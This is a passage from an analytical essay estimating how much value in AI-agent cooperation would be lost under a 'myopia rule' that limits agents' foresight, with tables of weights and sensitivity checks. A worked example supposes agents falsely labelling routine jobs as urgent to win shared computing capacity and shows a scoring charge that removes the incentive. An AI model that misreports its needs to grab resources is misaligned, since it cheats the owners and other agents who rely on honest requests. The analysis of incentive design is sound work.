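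Williams found that giving each player one more choice raises the number of games to nearly two billion. Real agents usually have far more than two choices, such as any price or level of quality, and there is no reason to expect the 5% figure to hold for them.

The other base rate comes from animals. Reciprocity among them works like the parts trade, in that one animal gives something up to help another and benefits only if it is helped later. Carter (2014) reports in *The reciprocity controversy* that most reviews by then had concluded that reciprocity was absent or very rare outside humans. Many cases of cooperation between unrelated animals may instead benefit both partners immediately. Wild dogs that hunt together can catch more per dog than they would alone, so no dog has to wait for a partner to return the favour. Much other animal cooperation is between relatives, who partly share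 a payoff because they share genes.

But Carter argues that reciprocity seems rare mainly because researchers have changed what they mean by the word. Reciprocity is also hard to see. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl and colleagues, 2025) found that superb starlings in Africa, including unrelated birds, took turns as breeders and helpers over their lifetimes. According to Columbia University's *Birds Form Bonds That Look a Lot Like Friendship*, the study combined genetic data with observations of thousands of interactions over 40 breeding seasons, from 2002 to 2021. A researcher who watched for two or three seasons would have seen birds helping non-relatives and getting nothing back.

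An operator who reads a month of agent logs could make the same mistake. If one firm's agent does another a favour in March and the other returns it in November, the favour will look like pure goodwill in the March logs, and the operator will wrongly conclude that a myopia rule would not affect it.

Even a reliable figure for animals would probably be too low for AI agents. Arizona State University's *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* describes research by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, who argue that reciprocity is common among humans and so rare in other animals because humans have third parties who judge disputes. AI agents can keep exact records and deal through platforms that settle complaints, so in this respect they are much closer to humans than to other animals. A count of species or behaviours also wouldn't show how much value each kind of cooperation produces, which w measures.

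### What AI agents use cooperation for now

A better way to set the weights is to start from what agents do and apply the test to each use.

| Use | Would an agent gain at first by stopping? | Class | What a myopia rule puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents working for one owner | No, if they share the result | Team | Delegation and checks that pay off later |
| Handovers between work sessions | Yes, it saves effort now | Team, with an investment | Documentation |
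| Shared protocols and data formats | No | Coordination | Moving to a better protocol |
| Shared computing capacity | Often | Dilemma, unless a scheduler sets limits | Restraint and honest requests |
| Buying and selling for different people | Yes, for the side that performs second | Dilemma, unless something protects the exchange | Quality and payment |
| Security warnings between firms | Yes, if a rival's loss is the firm's gain | Dilemma between rivals | Prompt warnings |

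Several of these uses, such as sharing computing capacity, can change class when someone changes the arrangement. Suppose two agents share a cluster that has one fast slot and one slow slot each day. Each day one agent, chosen at random, has an urgent job worth 10 in the fast slot and 4 in the slow one. The other has a routine job worth 5 in the fast slot and 4 in the slow one. If both label their jobs honestly, the urgent job gets the fast slot and the total is 14. If both always label their jobs "urgent", the cluster has to pick at random and the total averages 11.5.

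The agent with the routine job gains 0.5 on average by lying, because it gets the fast slot half the time. If false labels are discovered and permanently end honest labelling, each agent loses an average of 1.25 per day from then on, so the critical discount factor is 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29. An agent with a δ of 0 would lie every time it had a routine job.

The owner can fix this by taking 1 point off an agent's score for every urgent label. An agent with a routine job then loses 0.5 on average by lying, and an agent with an urgent job still gains 2 by telling the truth. The agents no longer need patience, and the owner loses nothing, since the points are only a bookkeeping entry. This takes much less work than the deposit because nobody has to inspect the jobs. It also suggests why s should be higher inside a company than between companies, where the charge would have to be real money and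 the firms would have to agree on who collects it.

Purchases that agents make for their human owners also vary in how much they depend on the seller's patience, meaning how much the seller cares about its future business. An agent that orders a standard product at a listed price, through a platform that refunds the buyer if nothing arrives, relies very little on the seller's patience. An agent that commissions a market analysis relies on it heavily, because the agent may not find out for months whether the work was any good.

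Nobody seems to have measured how the value of agents' cooperation divides among these uses. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that assist people, in fields such as medicine, logistics and finance, from agents that interact with one another. Even exact figures for those two groups wouldn't show how the value divides among the uses discussed here. A shopping assistant belongs to the first group but may deal mostly with sellers' agents, and a team of interacting agents may work entirely for one owner.

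Token counts would be easier to get, but they would exaggerate the importance of teams. Teams use many tokens, while an agent can agree to a large purchase in a few hundred. Counting messages has a similar problem, because a handover that fails for lack of a one-line note can waste a week of work.

A company can measure the weights for its own agents by sampling interactions from its logs, with more valuable interactions more likely to be drawn, and working out what the agent would have gained by defecting in each one. The logs should go back far enough to include favours that agents are slow to return. A sample of 100 interactions is enough to tell whether dilemmas account for closer to a tenth of the value or half of it, which would narrow the estimate considerably.

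### A worked estimate

Suppose a myopia rule lets each agent look ahead only to the end of its current task. The weights and other numbers below are all assumptions, although results from the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments give some support for the gap of 0.7 in dilemmas.

| Class | w | g | s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2% |
| Coordination | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
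| Dilemmas | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 8.7% |

The gap for teams would be right if a tenth of their value came from work that pays off only after an agent's own task is over, such as documentation. The gap is small partly because most recorded failures of agent teams were not caused by shirking, so patient teams have them too. Setting s to 0.8 assumes that developers can restore most of the lost work through the harness, van Duijn and colleagues' term for the code around a model that controls how it runs. For example, a harness can keep a task open until the agent has updated the progress file.

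For coordination, a gap of 0.05 would be right if myopic agents kept all their existing conventions, but one in ten of them produced only half the value of an available replacement that patient agents would have adopted. An s of 0.5 then means that somebody has the authority or money to organise the change in half of those cases.

Dilemmas make up a fifth of the value in this example but about four fifths of the loss. If dilemmas made up 50% of the value, teams 40% and coordination 10%, the loss would more than double.

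| Case | Teams | Coordination | Dilemmas | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas 0.2 of value, half the gap recovered | 1.2% | 0.5% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| Dilemmas 0.5 of value, half the gap recovered | 0.8% | 0.3% | 17.5% | 18.6% |
| Dilemmas 0.5 of value, nothing recovered | 0.8% | 0.3% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

These losses are shares of the maximum value of cooperation. They are somewhat larger as shares of what patient agents would actually produce. If patient agents realised 90% of the value in teams and coordination and 70% in dilemmas, they would produce 86% of the maximum in the first case. A loss of 8.7% of the maximum would then be about 10% of what they produce.

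Adding up the classes also assumes that each would keep its value if another failed, which won't always be true. A protocol for exchanging orders is worth little to firms that have stopped trading. In the first case, the rule halves the value of exchange, from 70% of its maximum to 35%. If half the value of coordination came from protocols that serve this exchange, up to another 5 percentage points could be lost too, bringing the total loss to nearly 14%.

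### Which numbers matter most

Changing one input at a time in the first case shows how much each input affects the estimate. When the weight of dilemmas changes, the remaining weight is divided between teams and coordination in the same ratio as before.

| Input | Range tried | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas' share of value (w) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5.4% to 18.6% |
| Part recovered in dilemmas (s) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 14.3% to 3.1% |
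| Gap in teams (g) | 0.02 to 0.5 | 7.7% to 13.5% |
| Gap in dilemmas (g) | 0.37 to 0.85 | 5.4% to 10.2% |
| Part recovered in teams (s) | 0.5 to 0.95 | 10.5% to 7.8% |

The estimated loss depends most on the share of value in dilemmas, and almost as much on how much of the gap is recovered in them. Each additional 10 percentage points of value in dilemmas adds about 3.3 points to the loss if half the gap is recovered, and 6.8 if none is. A company that finds 20 dilemmas in a sample of 100 interactions can be fairly confident that the true share is between 12% and 28%, which puts the loss between about 6% and 11% if the other assumptions are right. The part recovered is harder to measure, but a company could try deposits or delayed payment on a few contracts and count how many are honored.

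The order would be different under a stricter rule that kept an agent from looking beyond its present action. Most of what a team does would be at risk, because even an ordinary task takes many steps that bring a benefit only at the end. With a gap of 0.8 in teams, the total loss would be 17% if approval and the harness closed 80% of that gap, and 32% if they closed only half. The quality of the overseer's approval would then matter more than the number of dilemmas.

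Personal purchasing agents could change the estimate more than any other use. Agents acting for different people usually have no shared payoff or common employer, and often have not dealt with each other before. As people hand more of their buying and selling to such agents, the share of value in dilemmas should rise. Raising that share from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the estimated loss from about 9% to 19%.

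But agents that buy for the public are likely to do much of their buying through platforms, which can hold payments and refund buyers. If that raised the share recovered from 0.5 to about 0.78, the loss would stay at its original 8.7% even if half of all the value were in dilemmas. The loss therefore depends on whether these protections spread as fast as the agents do.

An average loss may not show which kinds of trade are harmed most. Suppose dilemmas make up half of the value. Four fifths of that half is in standard goods, where platforms recover 90% of the gap. The other fifth is in custom services, where only 10% is recoverable because buyers can't judge quality in time. The total loss is then about 10%. Custom services cause more than three fifths of that loss, though they make up only a tenth of all the value, so the rule would harm a seller of translations or market research far more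 than the total suggests.

Applying the rule to only some purchasing agents would not help much either. If half of them were myopic and they met at random, three quarters of all pairs would include at least one myopic agent. Where both sides have to be patient, as in the parts trade, applying the rule to half of the agents would therefore cause about three quarters of the loss caused by applying it to all of them. In prepaid exchanges, where only the seller needs patience, the loss would be smaller if buyers could tell which sellers were patient, because half of the trades would still have a patient seller.
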